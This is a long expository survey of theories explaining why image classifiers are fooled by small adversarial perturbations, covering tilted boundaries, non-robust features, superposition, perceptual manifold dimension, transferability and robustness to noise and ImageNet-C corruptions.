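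*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents another way to solve the task, without a conventional network. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. The method links points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, so the inner points form one large connected group and the outer points stay isolated. A classifier based on these links is provably robust for nearly all points. Since the task permits a robust answer, the fragility comes from what the networks learn.

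### How far the spheres resemble real images

Gilmer and colleagues found that any similar limit for MNIST would have to be much looser. They drew a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most and counted everything beyond it as an error. This hypothetical set of errors contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Its errors were therefore about five times closer than they had to be at that level of accuracy, whereas the sphere networks were near their limit.

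A sphere extends equally in every direction, while MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in many others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that real images may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel count, and that the geometry of spheres is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice. The sphere result still shows that fragility requires neither a hard task nor a visibly inaccurate classifier.

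One clue is a second flat boundary that Gilmer and colleagues drew, this time across a direction in which the digits barely vary. It cut off only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the boundary was 0.084.

### Two equally accurate rules

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already built an explanation on such directions. Two input values are enough to show the idea. Suppose that the first value, a, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that the second value, b, is always between −0.01 and 0.01 and has nothing to do with the class. Two possible rules are:

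- Choose the first class if a is positive.
- Choose the first class if a + 10b is positive.

Both rules are right every time, because 10b never exceeds 0.1 in size. But the input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first rule's boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's. Moving the input to roughly (0.99, −0.1) puts it on the second boundary while barely changing a. Ordinary test inputs would not reveal the problem, because b never gets near −0.1 in the data.

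The second boundary is the first one tilted by 84 degrees. A large tilt can change few labels even when the data vary slightly in the second direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated that with a variance of 1 in the first direction and one millionth in the second, tilting a boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs.

They offered this as an alternative to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small changes add up in a weighted sum. They objected that a linear classifier need not be fragile. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels, with a left half of random noise and a right half that was entirely black or entirely white. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, learned to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half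 grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5%. With regularisation, a setting that lets the classifier get some training examples wrong in exchange for smaller weights, the boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of the direct boundary midway between the class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier tilted its boundary by about 87 degrees to fit every noisy training image. Barely visible changes that looked like static could switch its answer, much as they do for GoogLeNet.

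The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s, where the tilt grew from about 4 to 83 degrees as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate setting, so part of the tilt was useful and the rest came from overfitting to accidents of the training data.

These experiments show that tilting can make linear classifiers fragile, but Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt, which is also unproven. Overfitting is a doubtful cause of the errors on the spheres, because the ReLU network was trained on 50 million different points and still misclassified points nearby.

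### Why training can prefer the fragile rule

Training can abandon a perfect rule for a fragile one. Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with every coefficient in the correct range and continued to train it. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training lowers the average loss, which can keep falling as the network becomes more confident on typical points, even if it misclassifies a few rare ones.

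Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training is biased toward fragile rules in a certain setting. They used an earlier theorem about training after a network has labelled every training example correctly. The loss can still fall if the scores grow, so the weights keep growing. Their relative sizes settle into a pattern that meets the basic conditions for being the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for its correct label.

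For a single weighted sum, this preference for small weights helps, because smaller weights that give the same score put the boundary farther from the input. An example from Vardi and colleagues shows that with many neurons, the preference can put the boundary closer instead.

Take d training inputs, each with the value √d in a different position and zeros everywhere else. The first half belong to one class and the second half to the other. Each of two networks has one ReLU neuron per training input, and the outputs of the first half count positively and those of the second half negatively:

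| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| What neuron j computes before the ReLU | (2/√d) × xⱼ − 1 | (1/√d) × xⱼ |
| Score on every training input | 1 or −1, correct | 1 or −1, correct |
| Change that reverses a score | longer than √d/2 | 2√2 is enough |

With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, √d/2 is about 27.7 and 2√2 is about 2.8. An attacker can reverse the fragile network's score for an input of the first class by adding 0.072 to each of the 1,536 positions that belong to the other class. Every neuron for that class was exactly at its threshold, so each now contributes a little, and together they move the score from 1 to −1. In the robust network, the constant −1 keeps all those neurons at zero, but it also requires larger weights, so the preference for small weights favours the fragile network.

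The general theorem covers networks with two layers of weights, two classes of roughly equal size, and training in infinitely small steps. It assumes that all training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, there is a robust network whose output label on any training input changes only if the input is moved by a distance proportional to √d, but training converges to networks that a much smaller change can fool. Adding or subtracting a single pattern, depending on the class, fools the trained network on every training input. The pattern depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other network of this type trained on the same data. This is one possible reason that changes made to fool one network often fool others.

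The theorem applies only when the number of training inputs is at most about a third of the number of dimensions, or far fewer if their directions are random. MNIST exceeds this limit because it has far more training images than dimensions. An extension allows larger training sets if only a small group of inputs has the lowest score, but that group must meet the same conditions. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and as many as d^1.5 random points, Vardi and colleagues found that a single small change still reversed the labels of at least 92% of the training points, and that networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. The labels in these experiments were random, so there was no rule to learn, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The theorem and the experiments cover only training points, not new inputs.

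### Averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data with a pattern to learn, in which the inputs form k clusters and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A similar real task might be separating animals from vehicles, with clusters for cats, dogs, cars and ships. A robust network would have a separate detector for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent instead gives each neuron roughly an average of the cluster centres.

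Averaging the centres lets an attacker fool the detector with a smaller change. Suppose the centres have length √d and are at right angles to each other. The smallest change that brings a centre's score to zero has a length equal to the score divided by the length of the weight vector. If the weights equal one centre, that centre scores d and the weight vector has length √d, so the attacker needs a change of length √d. If the weights are the average of k centres, each centre scores only d/k and the weight vector has length √(d/k), so a change of length √(d/k) is enough. With ten clusters, the required change is smaller by a factor of about three.

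The proof again covers a two-layer ReLU network, this time with a fixed second layer and very small initial weights. It assumes that the centres are exactly at right angles, that the noise around them is Gaussian and that the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. Unlike the result of Vardi and colleagues, it applies to training for a finite time and to new inputs from the same distribution.

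It also suggests training with more detailed labels. If the labels name the cluster, such as "cat" or "ship", the network learns separate detectors, and combining its answers into two classes gives a classifier that is robust up to a distance proportional to √d. Li and colleagues report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Detailed labels can't be a complete solution, though, because GoogLeNet, which has 1,000 classes, still labelled a panda "gibbon". A single class such as "panda" may still contain several distinct features that training averages together, but the theorem does not prove this for photographs.

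### Is feature compression the root cause?

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues compare neural networks with the best possible classifier. They conclude that a network's robustness can be as little as 1/√d of the optimum, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that would be about 2%.

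Every classifier, even an optimal one, can withstand larger random changes to its input than deliberately chosen ones. Gao and colleagues therefore argue in their preprint, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), that this gap alone cannot explain why neural networks are so fragile. An explanation must account for why networks are so much less robust than an optimal classifier.

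The simplest theorem in the preprint uses d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a nearest-point classifier withstands any change shorter than half that distance. The theorem assumes a linear network that gives each point a score of exactly 1 for its own label and 0 for every other. A label's score therefore cannot depend on any direction spanned by the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction. A typical point has length √d, but its component along that direction has a length of only about 1. An attacker needs to change only this small component, which Gao and colleagues call the compressed feature.

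Another theorem extends the result to 2^d points in two classes. Each point is a random combination of d patterns with coefficients of +1 or −1, and the sign of the last coefficient decides the class. The theorem again considers a linear network and assumes its exact outputs.

The preprint tests this second model with trained linear networks in 12 dimensions. In 18 runs that fitted all the training data and learned nearly the predicted weights, robustness averaged 0.36 of the optimum, close to the predicted 0.33. Small ReLU networks gave similar ratios, though 12 dimensions are too few to draw many conclusions about photographs.

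There is less evidence from real images. Gao and colleagues attacked five MNIST images of a 7 and compared the length of each change with half the distance to an artificial 1, made by erasing part of the 7. The ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. For ImageNet, they used four photographs of English springers and the closest available photographs of Afghan hounds. The changes needed to fool the network were roughly 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs. That distance also includes differences in background and pose, so an optimal classifier might switch its answer after a much smaller change, and the ratio probably makes the network look worse than it is. Even so, the ratio is far above 1/√d, which would be about 0.3% for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

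Compression is also nearly the same thing as a tilted boundary. In the example with a and b, the fragile rule's gradient is at 84 degrees to the line between the classes. The cosine of that angle, about 0.1, is both the compression ratio and the factor by which the tilt shrinks the distance to the boundary. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, a network can be less robust than the optimum only if its gradient deviates from the best direction. Finding compression in a fragile network is therefore expected and does not show what produced it.

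This evidence does not justify the term "root cause". The theorems take the trained network's outputs as given, so they do not explain why training would produce those outputs, a question that Vardi and colleagues and Li and colleagues address. The preprint leaves more general data, architectures and training methods to future work. Its experiments measure compression but do not test whether reducing it in a full-sized network improves robustness. They do support the narrower claim that, in small networks, the amount of compression predicts how far robustness falls short of the best possible.

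## What networks encode that small changes can disturb

Tilted boundaries and averaged features explain fragility in tasks where researchers know the correct rule. Nobody can write down the correct rule for photographs, so researchers working on real images have studied what trained networks respond to. One account is that networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label. Another is that they represent more features than they have dimensions, and a third is that they assign each class far too much of the input space.

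### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In the last section's two-value example, the fragile rule gave weight to a value unrelated to the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that in real datasets the faint values are often informative, so a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes.

Suppose we change the example so that a averages 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The averages for b are 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and b varies independently of a. If both follow bell curves, either value alone identifies the class 84% of the time. The best rule weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives a + 100b, and it is right 92% of the time. An average input of the first class, (1, 0.01), scores 2,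 and lowering b by slightly more than 0.02 makes the score negative. The less accurate rule based on a alone would not misclassify this input unless a fell by more than 1, a change about fifty times as large.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1,

- a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average;
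- it is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every input, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible;
- it is a useful, non-robust feature if it meets the first condition but not the second.

In the example, a and b are equally useful, with an average of 0.71 each. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.02, the average for a falls to 0.69 and the average for b falls to −0.71, so b now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a over b.

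To test whether real adversarial changes carry such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a target label for each CIFAR-10 training image and used PGD to alter the image until a normally trained network gave it that label. The L2 budget was 0.5, less than a third of the L2 length of a change that moves every value by 8/255. They gave each altered image its target label, trained a new network only on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. In one version they picked the targets at random. In the other, each class always received the label of the next class on the list, so every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. They repeated both versions with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

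| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because a network that learned from the visible content would call every clean bird a cat and score close to 0%, and random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Only the perturbations linked the label "cat" to real cats, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of cats.

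The formal definition is broader than the idea behind it. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that it also includes mixtures of a predictive, robust value and a meaningless, fragile one, such as the tilted rule a + 10b from the last section. Such mixtures cannot explain the experiment's result. If the attack had reversed only the meaningless part, the new network would have trained on the predictive part with the wrong label and failed on clean images.

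Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained normally on the altered images had 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. One trained normally on the original images had 95.3% and 0%.

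Robustness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method, but the gain from the data is limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to fragile features that remain in the supposedly robust pictures.

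### Are adversarial examples features or bugs?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies, one of which concerned a possible leak in the random-label version. A perturbation aimed at "cat" can make a picture very slightly more cat-like in ways that a person could recognise if they were stronger, and a model may be able to learn from this trace if it is consistent. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a model on only the ten features of a linear classifier that is provably robust to small changes. Its clean accuracy was 23.5% with the random-label pictures and 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the next-label pictures. Visible features therefore account for some of the 63.3% in the table for random labels, but probably for none of the 43.7% for next labels.

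Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and used it to label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, and it reached 49.7% on the normal test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels reached 91% on real digits. Wallace concluded that both his result and that of Ilyas and colleagues are forms of distillation, in which a new network trains on an old one's answers and so recovers what the old one learned.

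However, the two experiments pass on that knowledge in different ways. Wallace's labels came from the first network, so even its mistakes carry information about what it learned, such as an association between green and frogs if it labels a picture of a horse on grass "frog". In the next-label experiment, the labels came from a fixed rule instead of a network, so only the perturbation could carry information. Ilyas and colleagues also accept the word "distillation", as long as it means that useful features pass from one network to another.

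*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised a more serious challenge. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others of the same design, then searched for changes that fooled the target while the others still gave the correct label. These changes fooled the target about as often as ordinary PGD did, but hardly ever fooled a freshly trained network. He then repeated the next-label experiment with both kinds of change. The last column counts the next label on the list as correct, so it shows how often the new network followed the visible content.

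| How the training images were altered | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing about real images from changes that did not transfer. Nakkiran calls these changes bugs, meaning quirks of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data. He also built a task with no faint predictive pattern, in which each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. A deep network that had fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, including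 those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It was still robust after a single pass through the data, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable, as in the experiments of Tanay and Griffin.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never denied that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would leave the useful, fragile features in place. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim but refute the stronger one that the original paper's title suggests.

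The mix of bugs and features seems to depend on the strength of the attack. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack on the original network. They classify an adversarial example as a bug if that average hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of successful weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks relied mostly on features. In a separate test, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial images. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, but 86% of examples made to be non-transferable went back to the correct one. Small random changes therefore undo bugs easily, though this classification assumes that only features transfer and so cannot test that assumption.

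Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the fragile patterns deserve the name "features" even when they help with classification. They extracted robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and used each to train networks by methods that need no labels, such as matching two altered views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across all methods, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

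This evidence suggests that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to training a network to predict labels. The original claim is narrower as a result, but it still holds for classifiers, because predicting labels is their task. A shortcut that works on new photographs helps with that task, so training can still favor it.

### Superposition and interference

The second account concerns how a network stores its features, whatever they happen to be. Many researchers assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. If feature i has the direction vᵢ, with length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ, the layer's output is approximately

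h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … .

A later layer can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

Features stored in a layer don't interfere with each other if their directions are all at right angles, but a layer with n neurons has room for only n such directions. If a network stores more than n features in the layer, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using the output of a layer with 512 dimensions.

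Superposition works well as long as few features are active at once. Suppose that 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. If three of them are fully active, they add 0.3 to the target's reading, and the network can learn to subtract 0.3 and treat anything below zero as zero. An attacker can instead activate all 100 features by only 0.1 each. The interference is then

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0,

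as much as if the target feature itself were fully active. After the subtraction, 0.7 is still left. With random signs, the typical total would be only 0.1. This is the arithmetic of the weighted sum again, with features in place of pixels, and the same argument can apply at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to represent 100 input features with 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each feature is rarer in the training data. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt with a change 10% as long as an average input, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much average interference as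 the robust ones. The robust networks often withstood more than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Evidence from full-sized networks is more limited because nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that tries to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The autoencoder rebuilt outputs more accurately for ResNet-18 networks with stronger adversarial training, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. However, the outputs might also be easier to rebuild if the networks had only stopped responding to fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect.

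### When the overlaps are known

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the overlaps. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. The network must pass the inputs through a middle layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because they knew this rule for the correct label, they could discard any attack that changed it.

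They first worked out the most damaging change. Let W be the matrix that maps the input to the middle layer, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class. A change δ raises the target's score relative to the original's by (wₜ − wₛ)·Wδ. For a given L2 length, this is largest when

δ is proportional to Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions, even if it belongs to neither class. PGD found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between its changes and those the formula predicts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, averaged 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random changes.

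This agreement is unsurprising because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Varying the width of the middle layer gave stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell steadily as Stevinson and colleagues added classes without changing the width.

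They then looked for the same structure in vision transformers, a common design for image classifiers, after inserting a narrow layer before the final scores. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". To see whether overlaps explain such side effects, they compared each remaining class's overlap with the attack's direction to the effect of the pixel changes on that class's score. The table gives the average correlation between the two. The narrow layer had one fifth as many dimensions as there were classes, and the wide layer had equal numbers of both.

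| Dataset | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Interference between classes shapes attacks on networks that researchers have deliberately limited to few dimensions. But with two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% with ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, but interference explained little about them.

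Networks without an inserted layer gave similar results. Their last layer had 384 dimensions. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, concentrated most of the variation in fewer of these dimensions. As that number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The main objection to this account is that a typical CIFAR-10 network has ample room for ten class directions and is still very easy to fool. Superposition could be responsible in earlier layers, where far more features share the space, but these experiments did not show this. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

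### The size of the region assigned to a class

In their March 2026 preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 0.9. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes the threshold.

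They estimate the dimension of this set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal axes, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and it equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same along every axis. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

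The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1/2ᵈ, which is a half on a line but about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting the observed ratios of the two distances gives d. In high dimensions the result is too low unless there is an enormous number of samples, so for networks it is only a lower bound.

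For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20, respectively. For a standard ImageNet network, the figure was more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similar results, and its figure for "a photo of a bedroom" was about the same as for a string of random letters.

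Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks tended to have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and random noise images had to change more to reach them. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio and 150 by the neighbour method. In these networks, some samples from the few classes with the lowest dimension were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. Almost all the other samples looked like static.

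These results are correlations between properties of finished networks. Salvatore and colleagues did not train a network to have smaller regions and then check whether it became more robust. The causal argument comes from a toy model, in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

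(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. The first term is the distance that the image must cover in directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, so it shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance drops from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072.

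This derivation explains the trend but not the size of real adversarial changes. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The formula also depends on R, since a tiny ball can extend in every dimension and still be far from most images.

A deeper problem is that the sampling method makes the measured dimension depend on the network's fragility. If a tiny change is enough to make the network classify any noise image as a cat, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples are still nearly pure noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. A high participation ratio may therefore result from nearby errors rather than cause them. The human side of the comparison is also narrower than the network's, because it covers only photographs of cats, while people would also confidently recognise drawings and very grainy pictures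 of them.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The name refers to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and intentions. They regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, and warn that ensuring good behaviour over an exponentially large range of images and text may be even harder. The link to alignment is an analogy, because their experiments measure only networks' perception.

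### Why changes transfer between networks

The three accounts can all be true of the same network. It could learn a faint pattern because the pattern predicts the label, store it in a direction that overlaps others, and as a result classify images as cats when they contain nothing like one. The accounts conflict only if one is taken as the whole explanation. The rule a + 100b is fragile with two features and no superposition, and the networks of Stevinson and colleagues become fragile through overlap alone, although every input value in their task is legitimate evidence. In Nakkiran's black and white images, wrong labels were enough to cause fragility.

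They differ more clearly on transfer. If the attack alters predictive patterns, its changes should fool any network that has learned the same patterns, even from different examples. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that changes transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The shared pattern of Vardi and colleagues does not account for that finding, because it requires the same training data. Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the next-label pictures, which were made with a ResNet-50, were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's non-transferable changes, which taught a new network almost nothing, fit the same trend.

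Under superposition, transfer should depend on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way. Only the overlaps between feature directions matter, so rotating all the directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the input features of their toy task occurred together and compared 45 pairs of networks for each condition. When the features were independent, networks learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the features in pairs raised this to 33%. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Their vision transformers also developed similar overlaps from different random starting weights, as transfer would require, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between networks.

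These two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because networks trained on similar photographs will probably share both the patterns and the overlaps. A decisive test would have to change how a full-sized network arranges its features without changing which features it learns. The size of a class's region could explain why every network has an error near every image, but it leads to no definite prediction about transfer, because the errors could lie in different directions for different networks.

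## Random noise, blur and other image corruption

Noise, blur and fog can make a classifier fail even though nobody chose them to do so. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same problem. The argument starts from a formula that converts an error rate under Gaussian noise into a distance to the decision boundary.

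### From an error rate to a distance

Take an image at L2 distance d from a flat boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. In any number of dimensions, that component is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the label changes when the draw is larger than d. If this happens in a share μ of draws, then

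d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, as in the formula for the spheres. The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has length σ√n for an image with n values, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. A classifier can therefore label 99% of noisy copies of a photograph correctly and still have an error about 170 times closer to the original than those copies typically are.

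A noise test that produces no errors does little to rule out a small change that would cause one. With σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at distance 1.0 is ten standard deviations away, so the noise would cross it about once in 10²³ draws. Yet a change of length 1.0, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each value by only 0.0026, less than the smallest step an image file can record. If 1,000 draws produce no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which would mean a flat boundary is more than 0.27 away. A million draws without an error would raise that distance only to about 0.45. Increasing σ helps more than adding draws, because the distance grows in proportion to σ, but the assumption of a flat boundary then has to hold over a longer distance.

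To test the formula on deep networks, Ford and colleagues took each test image, found the noise level at which the network misclassified it 1% of the time, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and others on noisy images, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD searched only up to a distance of 1, so the test shows agreement only for nearby boundaries.

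The error rate for one wrong label can give a misleading impression of how close the nearest error is. In one of their examples, adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 for that label, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

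A second result, similar to the theorem about the spheres, needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues tested five networks and found them already close to this limit, so their noisy images could be much farther from errors only if the error rate under noise fell. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image to an error.

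These results link adversarial changes to Gaussian noise. Unlike Gaussian noise, fog and blur change an image in particular directions that depend on its content, so an error rate under fog cannot simply replace μ in the formula. Researchers have to measure the effects of such corruptions directly.

### How ImageNet-C is built

The standard test set for this purpose is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. Each type imitates something that can happen to a real picture:

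| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera approaching an object quickly |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice crystals on a lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

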